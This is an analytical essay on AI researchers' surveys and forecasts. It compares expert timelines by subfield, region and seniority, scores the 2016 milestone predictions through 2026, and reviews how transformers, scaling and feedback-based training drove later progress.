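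The other panel wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. The panel's 17 members included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, one of Ford's interviewees, so it was not an entirely new sample of opinion. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, they had to forecast how AI might change a typical North American city in areas such as transport, health care and education. They could do that without deciding what AGI would need.

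## Differences by subfield, seniority and region

The seven interviewees in Ford's book who had advanced neural networks mostly wanted to build on them, while Ford described the other 16 as generally agnostic about deep learning or critical of it. Surveys could show whether this divide by background held across the wider field, but of the several that compared groups of respondents, only one compared their views on methods. The others compared their predicted dates for human-level AI, which are a poor guide to their views on methods.

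### Views on methods

Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference between their four groups' choices of method. About 33 of the 72 AGI conference participants ticked whole brain emulation, while none of the 29 most cited authors did. If the two groups had held the same views, chance would have produced a split this extreme about once in a million tries, so the difference is almost certainly real. However, it concerns copying a brain in software rather than whether neural networks would be enough.

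Groups this small would have had to disagree a great deal to produce a significant difference on any of the other 16 options, including neural networks and completely unknown methods. If people in two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ tick a box at a rate of about *p*, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

and the true difference has to be about 2.8 times as large for a survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. About 40 percent of all respondents ticked neural networks. At that rate, the theory conference (43 people) and the AGI conferences (72) would have had to differ by 26 percentage points. For the AGI participants and the most cited authors the figure is 30 points, and for the most cited authors and the Greek association (26 people) it is 37. A gap of 30 percent against 50 would have gone undetected about half the time even between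 the larger groups.

The groups also don't match the divide in Ford's book between supporters and critics of neural networks. They were theorists, people interested in AGI, members of a national association and famous authors, and each group could have included people from both sides.

### Dates by field

People who worked on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found this difference in the median dates for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The two groups' medians differed more on what would happen afterwards.

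| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

The theory conference had a reputation for scepticism, but its median year for a 50 percent chance was within two years of the medians for the Greek association and the most cited authors. These medians exclude the firmest sceptics, who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for a 50 percent chance, but if most of them came from the theory conference, counting them should make its median somewhat later.

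Walsh suspected that the AGI participants had pulled the overall median in Müller and Bostrom's survey earlier, and he expected other researchers to be more cautious. The AGI participants' effect accounts for about half of the gap between the two surveys. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, their three groups outside AGI said 2048 to 2050, and Walsh's AI researchers said 2061.

Published predictions show a similar pattern. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* grouped forecasts made since 2000 by the forecaster's occupation. The median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts notes that this gap could arise even if nobody's judgement were biased. Guesses about a hard question vary widely, and if the people with the most optimistic guesses enter a field, its average forecast will be too early.

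Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested the difference more carefully in 2018 with a regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding others constant. If the human-level AI conference in Prague had attracted more company founders than the other two conferences, for example, an effect of the job could have looked like an effect of the conference in a plain comparison of averages. Their model included conference, job role, region of residence and gender. They dropped seven respondents with unrelated jobs, such as sales or journalism, leaving 157 respondents.

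The model has two equations for each of five forecasts. One predicts the logarithm of the number of years until a 50 percent chance, and the other predicts the logarithm of the gap between the 10 and 90 percent dates, a measure of uncertainty. The method estimates both together because the same person's errors in the two are likely to be related. With natural logarithms, a coefficient β multiplies the number of years by e^β, so a coefficient of −0.69 halves it. The table shows the multipliers for people at the Prague conference, compared with those at ICML and IJCAI.

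| Forecast | Years until a 50% chance | Gap between 10% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | × 0.69 | × 0.59 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | × 0.51 | × 0.43 |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | × 0.50 | × 0.49 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | × 0.54 | × 0.54 |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | × 0.46 | × 0.47 |

The Prague attendees expected to wait about half as long in every case except the first, where the effect was smaller and not quite significant at the 5 percent level (*p* = 0.061). Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concluded that these attendees were less uncertain, but most of that difference follows from their earlier dates. Someone who changes a forecast of 20, 50 and 100 years to 10, 25 and 50 has cut the range from 80 years to 40 without becoming more certain relative to the length of the wait.

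Attendees of the Prague meeting gave earlier dates than those at ICML, which is surprising if late dates reflect doubts about deep learning. ICML is a machine learning conference, while the Prague meeting brought together research on AGI, hybrid systems and designs inspired by biology, so it probably attracted more people who wanted something other than plain deep learning. They may have thought a different method would reach human-level AI sooner, or they may have gone to Prague because they already expected it soon. The survey had no question about which methods they favoured.

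Together, the traits in the model explained only 6 to 16 percent of the variation in the date forecasts. Most of the disagreement was between people for whom the model predicted similar forecasts.

Outside AGI, subfield seems to have made little difference to the dates researchers predicted. The AI researchers and roboticists Walsh surveyed gave median dates only four years apart for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. On average, the AI researchers thought 31.1 of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, and the roboticists thought 29.0 were (*p* = 0.096). The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from about zero to five occupations, so this result, unlike Müller and Bostrom's, is precise enough to rule out a large gap. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added two more machine learning venues and two broader AI venues to the two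 machine learning conferences surveyed in 2016. Authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

### Region

The largest gap in the 2016 Expert Survey was between regions. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. In a regression that also included gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, the predicted wait was about 2.9 times as long for people educated in North America, and 1.7 times as long for those educated in Europe, as for those educated in Asia.

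The gap was much less regular when the survey asked about jobs. These are the numbers of years until a 50 percent chance of automation, by region of undergraduate study:

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

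The forecasts from people educated in Asia don't seem to come from a settled theory about what AI needs. Greater faith in existing methods should also have led them to give much earlier dates for automating AI research, but their forecast for that job was only 12 percent shorter than the North American one, and the European group gave the earliest date. The Asian group also expected all occupations to be automated slightly before AI research, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation.

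The HLMI gap reappeared in later surveys. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reported on a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. Respondents educated in Asia gave shorter forecasts than those educated in North America. They give the difference as 49 percent in the text, but the coefficient in the corresponding model implies about 38 percent. They warn that none of their significant regression results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, people educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

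The 2018 conference survey suggests the opposite. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' coefficients imply that people in Asia gave forecasts 51 to 86 percent longer than those of people in North America, depending on the scenario, though the paper does not test that difference directly. The two results can both be right, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues recorded where people lived and Grace and colleagues recorded where they had studied. Someone who took a first degree in Beijing and then moved to California would count as Asian in Grace and colleagues' survey and as North American in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey. Neither survey had a question that could show whether region affected views on deep learning.

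### Seniority and gender

Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between researchers' forecasts and either their seniority, measured as years since starting a PhD, or their citations. One standard deviation more seniority went with a forecast about 10 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15 percent shorter to 42 percent longer. For citations, the estimate was 10 percent shorter, with an interval from 30 percent shorter to 17 percent longer. Either effect would be small compared with the gap between regions.

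In the 2019 survey, both estimates changed direction. More experienced researchers gave slightly earlier dates and more cited researchers gave slightly later ones, but again neither result was significant. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not measure seniority directly, but their respondents' job roles give a rough idea of it. Graduate students' forecasts were about 20 to 30 percent longer than academics', although they did not test this difference either. The estimates point in different directions, so there is no good evidence that seniority led researchers to expect earlier or later dates.

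Zhang and colleagues also followed 49 people from the 2016 survey. Over three years, the group's combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, and even a significant one couldn't have been attributed to seniority alone, because the field had also changed.

Etzioni polled only AAAI Fellows, who are senior researchers. AI Impacts notes that Fellows have usually made important contributions for at least ten years. Nearly all of them put superintelligence more than 25 years away or said "never", but no junior researchers answered the same question, so nobody can say whether this was unusual. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also given dates more than 25 years away, for only a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Walsh suggested comparing the poll with Müller and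 Bostrom's question about a 90 percent chance, to which 16.5 percent of respondents answered "never". Among the Fellows, 25 percent said "never", a difference that could be due to chance.

The most senior researchers may still have differed from the rest, and the big surveys could have missed this because few of them took part. The 2016 respondents averaged 2,741 citations, compared with 4,528 for a sample of non-respondents. The median person in the regression had spent six years in their area, so its results are weak evidence about researchers like Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades.

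Women gave earlier dates than men in the 2016, 2018 and 2019 regressions, but the difference was not significant in any of the date forecasts. Women made up 5 percent of the 2016 sample, and only seven took part in the 2018 survey. If gender had no effect, the differences in three surveys would still all point in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### Why Ford's interviewees look more divided

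The weak differences between most survey groups don't contradict the divide Ford described. The survey differences are mainly about when AGI would arrive, whereas Ford divided his interviewees by their attitude to deep learning. The rest of the field could therefore have been just as divided over methods. It is unknown whether Ford's interviewees also disagreed by background about timing, because 16 of their 18 dates are anonymous.

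Small samples explain less, because they could hide a moderate difference in Müller and Bostrom's results on methods but not a very large one. If 80 percent of the most cited authors and 40 percent of the AGI participants had ticked neural networks, the difference would almost certainly have shown up in the survey. If the supporters and critics of deep learning were spread across all four groups, even a much larger survey with the same groups would not have shown the divide.

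Ford's choice of prominent people may also have made the divide look sharper than it was. Suppose deep learning researchers and everyone else form two equally large camps, and confidence in neural networks follows a bell curve in each, with the average half a standard deviation higher among the deep learning researchers. They would then make up 60 percent of the people with confidence above the overall average, but 77 percent of those at least two standard deviations above it. A writer who picked the best-known advocates of each view would therefore find a much clearer divide than one who picked researchers at random.

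*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a similar pattern among language researchers, who gave their own views in a survey and guessed how common each view was. The idea that scale alone would solve most of the field's problems was less popular, and less controversial, than they had thought. This makes it plausible that public arguments exaggerated the divide in 2018 too, but doesn't show by how much.

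Measuring differences by subfield would have required asking a sample of ordinary researchers for their subfield and, as Ford asked Hinton, whether neural networks were the future of AI or a dead end. Each existing survey covered only part of this. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents which research area they had worked in longest, but not which methods they thought human-level AI needed. Müller and Bostrom asked about methods, but recorded only broad academic disciplines, and most of their respondents chose computer science.

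## How the 2016 milestone forecasts turned out

The 2016 respondents left little record of their views on methods, but they made forecasts that can now be checked. Grace and colleagues asked them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and proving theorems. Respondents expected AI to achieve many of these milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

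### How respondents forecast the milestones

Each respondent got four randomly chosen milestones, so only 24 to 52 people considered each one. Some gave the number of years until the task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible (fixed probabilities). Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed years). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it with less than a year's work, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

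As with HLMI, the form of the question affected the answers, so an assessment of the forecasts can depend on which answers it uses. In the medians that AI Impacts published, people who gave dates gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance within ten years, while people who gave probabilities gave only 16 that chance. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got 20. For the school essay, the median date for an even chance was 2023, but the median probability of success by 2026 was only 25 percent.

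The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Respondents gave a 70 percent chance that an AI would beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2 within ten years. That forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happened and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it didn't.

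### The 2023 scoring

In March 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the median forecasts of respondents who had given dates. A milestone counted as feasible if a laboratory could meet it within a year, so Levermore compared the milestones respondents had expected to be feasible after five and a half years with those publicly met by February 2023. Respondents had expected about 9, and Levermore judged that 10 had been met, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15.

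The 10 were:

- grouping unfamiliar objects into classes
- making a new video of a scene from a different angle
- transcribing speech
- learning to sort long lists
- writing simple Python programs
- answering three kinds of factual question (counted as three milestones)
- explaining moves in a game
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series

The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed, or up to 10 percent if none had, which makes the sum easy to reproduce:

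| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Met | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80, or 0.21 per milestone |

An earlier version of Levermore's post gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then changed StarCraft from met to unmet and explaining moves from unmet to met. Only the second change affected the score, because the StarCraft forecast was 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

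Levermore also calculated what the score would have been if respondents had expected every milestone later or sooner. It would have been about 0.27 if they had expected the milestones to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected them 1.5 times sooner. Changes by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. Levermore took this as slight evidence that the experts had the overall pace about right.

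The experts did well at predicting how many milestones would be met, but there is only weak evidence that they knew which would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, but this was a single shuffle. With the same rounding, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would do as well as the real forecasts or better. A forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by answering 31 percent every time.

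Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in generating text and writing code, and more slowly in playing games and in robotics. For example, all three question-answering milestones had been met, although respondents had put two of them ten years away. The milestones for StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry and learning Atari games in 20 minutes were all unmet, although respondents had given each at least an even chance of being met by the time of Levermore's assessment.

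### Disputes over the verdicts

Many of the verdicts could have been the opposite. The survey's sorting milestone required a system to learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, and critics doubted that the program Levermore counted had done that. The Python milestone described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but language models had been trained on a great deal of sorting code, so it is unclear whether they qualified.

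The essay milestone was the most contested. It required AI to write an essay that would earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and Levermore counted it as unmet. In the LessWrong discussion of Levermore's scoring, a commenter said they had asked ChatGPT for an essay on the survey's example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution. The commenter's friend, a history teacher, gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore thought GPT-4, a newer model, probably did meet the standard.

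If a milestone was forecast at 10 percent, changing it from unmet to met adds 0.8 to the sum of squared errors and 0.025 to their average, the Brier score. Counting the essay milestone as met would have raised the score to 0.24, and one more such change would have made it worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time.

The rounding matters less. Levermore thought it penalised the experts unfairly, because a milestone given a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after six would count as 10 percent until the sixth year. However, drawing straight lines between the dates instead gives an expected total of 9.2 milestones and a score of 0.22, almost the same as before. This raises some forecasts that came true, but it also raises the forecast for Angry Birds, which did not come true, from 50 to 80 percent.

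Two other assessments disagreed about which milestones had been met. Zhang and colleagues checked the same forecasts at the start of 2022 and counted Pluribus, which beat top poker players in 2019, and Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, as the only two successes. They calculated that the respondents had expected 3.9 successes by then, with a 95 percent interval of 1 to 7. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded all 32 milestones separately and dated four successes to 2021 or earlier. Only poker was on both lists. Alexander and Levermore did not count the Atari milestone, which required beating professional testers on every game.

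Zhang and colleagues also summarised the 2016 answers by a different method, which gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being met by late 2033. Grace and colleagues' method had given early 2025, 8.8 years after the survey. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording from "feasible" to "achieved and made public" in their own 2019 survey, because outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory could do if it tried.

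Alexander was at first very impressed with the 2016 forecasts, and found that six milestones had come earlier than the median date and six later. The 2022 repeat of the survey changed his mind. Its respondents expected an AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, but Pluribus had already reached it in 2019. Alexander suspected that people say a moderately hard task is five or ten years away whenever they are asked. If so, the 2016 group had been asked at a lucky time.

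The 2016 answers fit this suspicion. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median date for a 50% chance of being reached was exactly ten years away. These 15 include assembling any LEGO set, writing a hit song and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. It seems unlikely that researchers had separate reasons for putting all of these in the same year.

### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

The ten-year forecasts came due in May and June 2026. The people who gave probabilities made these forecasts directly, which avoids the rounding. The ten milestones that Levermore counted as feasible in 2023 are still feasible, and at least three more have become feasible since.

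One milestone is the school essay, which Alexander dated to 2023. Another is to perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The median respondent gave this a 5 percent chance of happening within ten years. In December 2025 the start-up Axiom entered AxiomProver, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor passed on the problems as each part of the exam began. The system solved 8 of the 12 problems within the exam time and, according to Axiom's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, which contains the proofs, solved the other four over the following days.

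Carina Hong of Axiom told Thought Economics that the system scored 90 points out of 120, more than any of the roughly 4,000 contestants had scored the year before. Eight full solutions are worth only 80 points, so the two accounts don't quite match. But the milestone's wording has no time limit, and the system eventually solved every problem.

The third milestone was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. Respondents gave this a 30 percent chance. On 19 April 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50:26, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). It steered itself, and WDEF's *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that it ran on the city's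 streets. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) gives the human record as 57:20.

The robot averaged 11:57 per 5 kilometres. Joshua Cheptegei's track record for that distance, set in 2020, is 12:35. The robot did not do exactly what the survey described, because its race was longer than 5 kilometres and the humans in Beijing ran separately. Still, a robot that can keep up that pace for 21 kilometres can presumably keep it up for 5.

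### Theorems and the word "routinely"

Respondents also gave the milestone for mathematical research a 5 percent chance. It required a system to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and to come up with the theorems itself.

By mid-2026 AI systems were proving new theorems. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had settled in recent months, with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. In January Cotra had given only a roughly 20 percent chance that an AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August, Cotra thought this seemed to have happened in spirit, although several people doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough to write the whole paper.

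Another test, First Proof, came out just before the deadline, with ten mathematical problems that the AI systems had not seen before. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported on 12 June that the best system had solved six and fallen short of top mathematicians. Scientific American put the best score at six or seven, and described a system that could query several other companies' models when it got stuck. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer, and the proofs left out many citations.

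Whether solving six problems out of ten counts as "routinely" depends on the comparison. An assistant who got four proofs in ten wrong would need constant checking, but few mathematicians could solve six research problems outside their specialty. People also chose the problems, so First Proof didn't test whether a system could come up with theorems worth proving. The milestone was met on a generous reading, but the evidence from mid-2026 doesn't settle whether it was met on a strict one.

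### The score after ten years

Five other milestones with striking forecasts are also unsettled: Angry Birds, StarCraft, LEGO, laundry and a bestselling novel. Levermore and Alexander both judged in 2023 that no AI had met any of them. Those verdicts may no longer hold in 2026, so the table gives the squared gap for each possible outcome.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Outcome | Gap if met | Gap if unmet |
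|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 5% | Met, December 2025 | 0.90 | |
| School essay | 25% | Met, 2023 | 0.56 | |
| 5-kilometre race | 30% | Met, April 2026 | 0.49 | |
| Simple Python programs | 50% | Met by 2023 | 0.25 | |
| Publishable theorems | 5% | Disputed | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Bestselling novel | 1% | Unmet in 2023 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Laundry | 55% | Unmet in 2023 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Any LEGO set | 57.5% | Unmet in 2023 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
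| StarCraft | 70% | Unmet in 2023 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Angry Birds | 90% | Unmet in 2023 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The first four gaps add up to 2.21. If the 2023 verdicts still hold and the theorems don't count, the other six add 1.94, for a Brier score of 0.41. If the theorems do count, the score is 0.50. The respondents would score best if AI could do everything in the games and robotics rows by mid-2026 but could not write a bestseller or meet the strict standard for theorems. The last six gaps would then add 0.49, for a score of 0.27. However the open cases are settled, the forecasts for these ten milestones did worse than answering 50 percent each time, which would have scored 0.25.

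These ten include the respondents' most and least confident forecasts, so they are a harsh test. Across all 32 milestones, the ten-year probabilities add up to 12.9 expected successes, and at least 13 milestones have been met. If none of the other 19 were met, the total would nearly match the forecast, but the Brier score would be 0.26, again slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. Depending on which of those 19 were met, the score could be from 0.21 to 0.45.

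The definition of feasibility adds to the uncertainty, because a success proves that a task was feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. Angry Birds had an annual AI competition, but a large laboratory had little to gain from winning it. The unmet StarCraft milestone is stronger evidence of infeasibility because DeepMind put a major effort into the game. Its AlphaStar system reached the top league in 2019, but it did not reliably beat the very best players, and it did not play from video of the screen, which the milestone required.

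### Language and mathematics compared with games and robotics

The pattern Levermore noticed in 2023 had become clearer by 2026, mainly because of mathematics. Nine of the milestones involved text, code or mathematics: the three kinds of factual question, the essay, the novel, Python, sorting, the Putnam competition and theorems. Ten required playing a game or controlling a robot.

| Group | Milestones | Expected within ten years | Known to be met |
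|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code and mathematics | 9 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Games and robotics | 10 | 5.0 | 2 (poker and the race) |

Counting the theorem milestone would bring the first group's total to 8. Counting the Atari milestone would bring the second group's total to 3, if one accepts Zhang and colleagues' verdict. The second group's total could still reach its forecast if at least three of the eight unsettled tasks were feasible by mid-2026. In the first group, AI had already met more than twice as many milestones as respondents expected.

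The respondents therefore got the order partly backwards. They thought that within ten years AI was eleven times as likely to match a shop assistant at folding laundry as to match the best Putnam entrants. Perhaps they judged a task's difficulty by how few people could do it, but the survey doesn't show how they arrived at their numbers.

AI was also improving quickly at games by 2026. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, finished the video game Pokémon Red in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps. In June, a newer model finished a remake in about 50 hours. Neither result meets the 2016 milestone for unfamiliar games, which required an AI to play a randomly chosen game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of practice. In the card game Slay the Spire, agents won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one.

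### The 2018 calibration questions

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also included four near-term questions in their 2018 conference survey to find out how well their respondents could forecast. Two were about whether self-driving cars would be available at level 4 (no driver needed within a limited area or set of conditions) by the end of 2019 and at level 5 (no driver needed anywhere) by the end of 2021. The third was about the quality of DeepMind's future milestones. For the fourth, respondents in Stockholm estimated the chance that OpenAI would beat a professional team at Dota 2, and those in Prague estimated the chance that someone would use deepfakes (realistic fake videos) to influence the coming American elections.

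The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues does not include the answers, so we can't use it to score them. Some outcomes are clear anyway. No company had a level 5 car by the end of 2021. By late 2019 Waymo was carrying a few passengers around Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, which may or may not count as availability. OpenAI's Dota 2 team lost to professionals in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019, so the right answer depends on the deadline.

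The preprint reports that 41 of the 157 experts in the analysis gave a probability of 0 or 100 percent to at least one of these questions. A forecast of 100 percent that turns out wrong has a squared gap of 1, the worst possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered such certainty a mistake unless the person had inside information. They tested whether these experts' long-range forecasts differed from those of the others, but the results were inconclusive.

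### Why accurate dates say little about breakthroughs

Even a perfect score on the milestones would not show that respondents were right about what AI needed. Suppose three researchers each gave a 50 percent chance that an AI would write simple Python programs within ten years. One expected this to come from larger neural networks, another from a new kind of network, and the third from a hybrid with symbolic methods. All three would get the same Brier score, although at most one of them would be right about which approach worked.

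People who forecast narrow tasks well may not forecast HLMI well. Levermore warned that accuracy over a few years might not carry over to longer periods. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between people's forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI.

The forecasts that missed are just as hard to interpret. A researcher who gave the Putnam milestone a 5 percent chance, like one who gave a late date for HLMI, may have thought that a new idea was needed or that there wasn't enough computing power. Even a researcher who thought a new idea was needed could have been wrong about that, or right about it but wrong about how soon someone would have the idea. We can't tell which of these happened from the 2025 exam result unless we also know how the successful systems were built.

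## Whether progress after 2018 needed new ideas

Most of the deep learning researchers Ford interviewed in 2018 thought that human-level AI needed new ideas. That view can mean several things, and they have fared differently since:

- Progress from known methods would soon stall.
- Particular abilities would not come without particular new ideas. For example, a network might have to link words to objects before it could understand language.
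- Human-level AI as a whole needs more than the methods of 2018.

A researcher could believe the last of these and still expect neural networks to keep improving for decades. Among the seven deep learning researchers, Hinton came closest to predicting a stall. He said the field would get stuck without radical changes, but he didn't say when that would happen.

### From the transformer to GPT-4

In June 2017, eight months before Ford's first interview, Google researchers published the transformer, a design for networks that process sequences such as sentences. The leading design before it, the LSTM, read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer lets each word draw information directly from other words, which is called attention. When it processes word *i*, it gives word *j* the weight

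*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the two words, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In "The cake wouldn't fit in the tin because it was too wide", a trained network can give "cake" a large weight when it processes "it". During training, the network doesn't have to summarize the earlier words before it processes the next one, so graphics chips can work on a whole passage at once.

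Bengio's group added attention to translation networks in 2014, and "Attention Is All You Need" later introduced the transformer, showing that most of the older machinery around attention was unnecessary. The transformer could count as a conceptual breakthrough or as a very good simplification. Either way, it was already a known method when Ford's interviewees told him that known methods were not enough.

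OpenAI then trained a series of transformers to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, from May 2020, had about 117 times as many weights (175 billion) and learned from about 14 times as much text (570 gigabytes). GPT-3 kept GPT-2's design except for a change to the attention patterns, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

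Between the two, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that a language model's prediction error (its loss) falls smoothly as the model, the data and the computing power grow. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the number of layers mattered little within a wide range. The relationship with computing power *C* has roughly the form

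loss = *L*₀ + *k* × *C*^(−α)

where *L*₀ is the part of the error that no model can remove. In later experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured α at 0.093 for transformers. At that rate, ten times more computing power removes 19 percent of the avoidable error, and halving it takes about 1,700 times more. Improvement gets steadily more expensive, but a laboratory can predict it before spending the money. It can't predict so easily which abilities a lower error will bring.

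GPT-3 is the best example of progress through scaling. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The larger versions were much better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that this had come "merely from scaling model and training data size". The argument for calling GPT-3 a breakthrough is that choosing to scale a text predictor was itself a new idea, since most researchers had been building a separate system for each task and few expected a text predictor to replace so many of them.

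ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96 percent on the difficult grade-school science questions, up from a best score of 42 percent in November 2018. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new ideas.

### Learning from feedback and from checked answers

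ChatGPT needed a further stage of training, because a model that only predicts text may well answer a question with more questions, as a web page might. OpenAI had people compare pairs of answers and trained a second network to give each answer a score *r*, so that the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

matched their choices. A lead of two points, for instance, means that people prefer A about 88 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to write answers with higher scores.

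This training made a large difference and took little computing power. In OpenAI's tests in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. That is a strong argument that scale alone did not produce ChatGPT. However, the basic method already existed in 2018. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, had published it in June 2017 and used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applying it to language models was new.

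The next stage came from letting models write out their reasoning. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems if the prompt showed intermediate steps, or merely told the model to think step by step. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning. In a simple version of the method, the model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks each one, and training changes every weight *w* by

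Δ*w* = η × (*R* − *b*) × ∂log *p* / ∂*w*

where *R* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the average of *R* over all the attempts, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. If three attempts in ten succeed, each success has a factor of 0.7 and becomes more likely, while each failure has a factor of −0.3 and becomes less likely.

Versions of this rule date from the early 1990s. If every attempt fails, *R* and *b* are both 0 and the weights don't change, so the rule was of little use for hard reasoning then. The starting model has to succeed occasionally, and scaling produced models that did.

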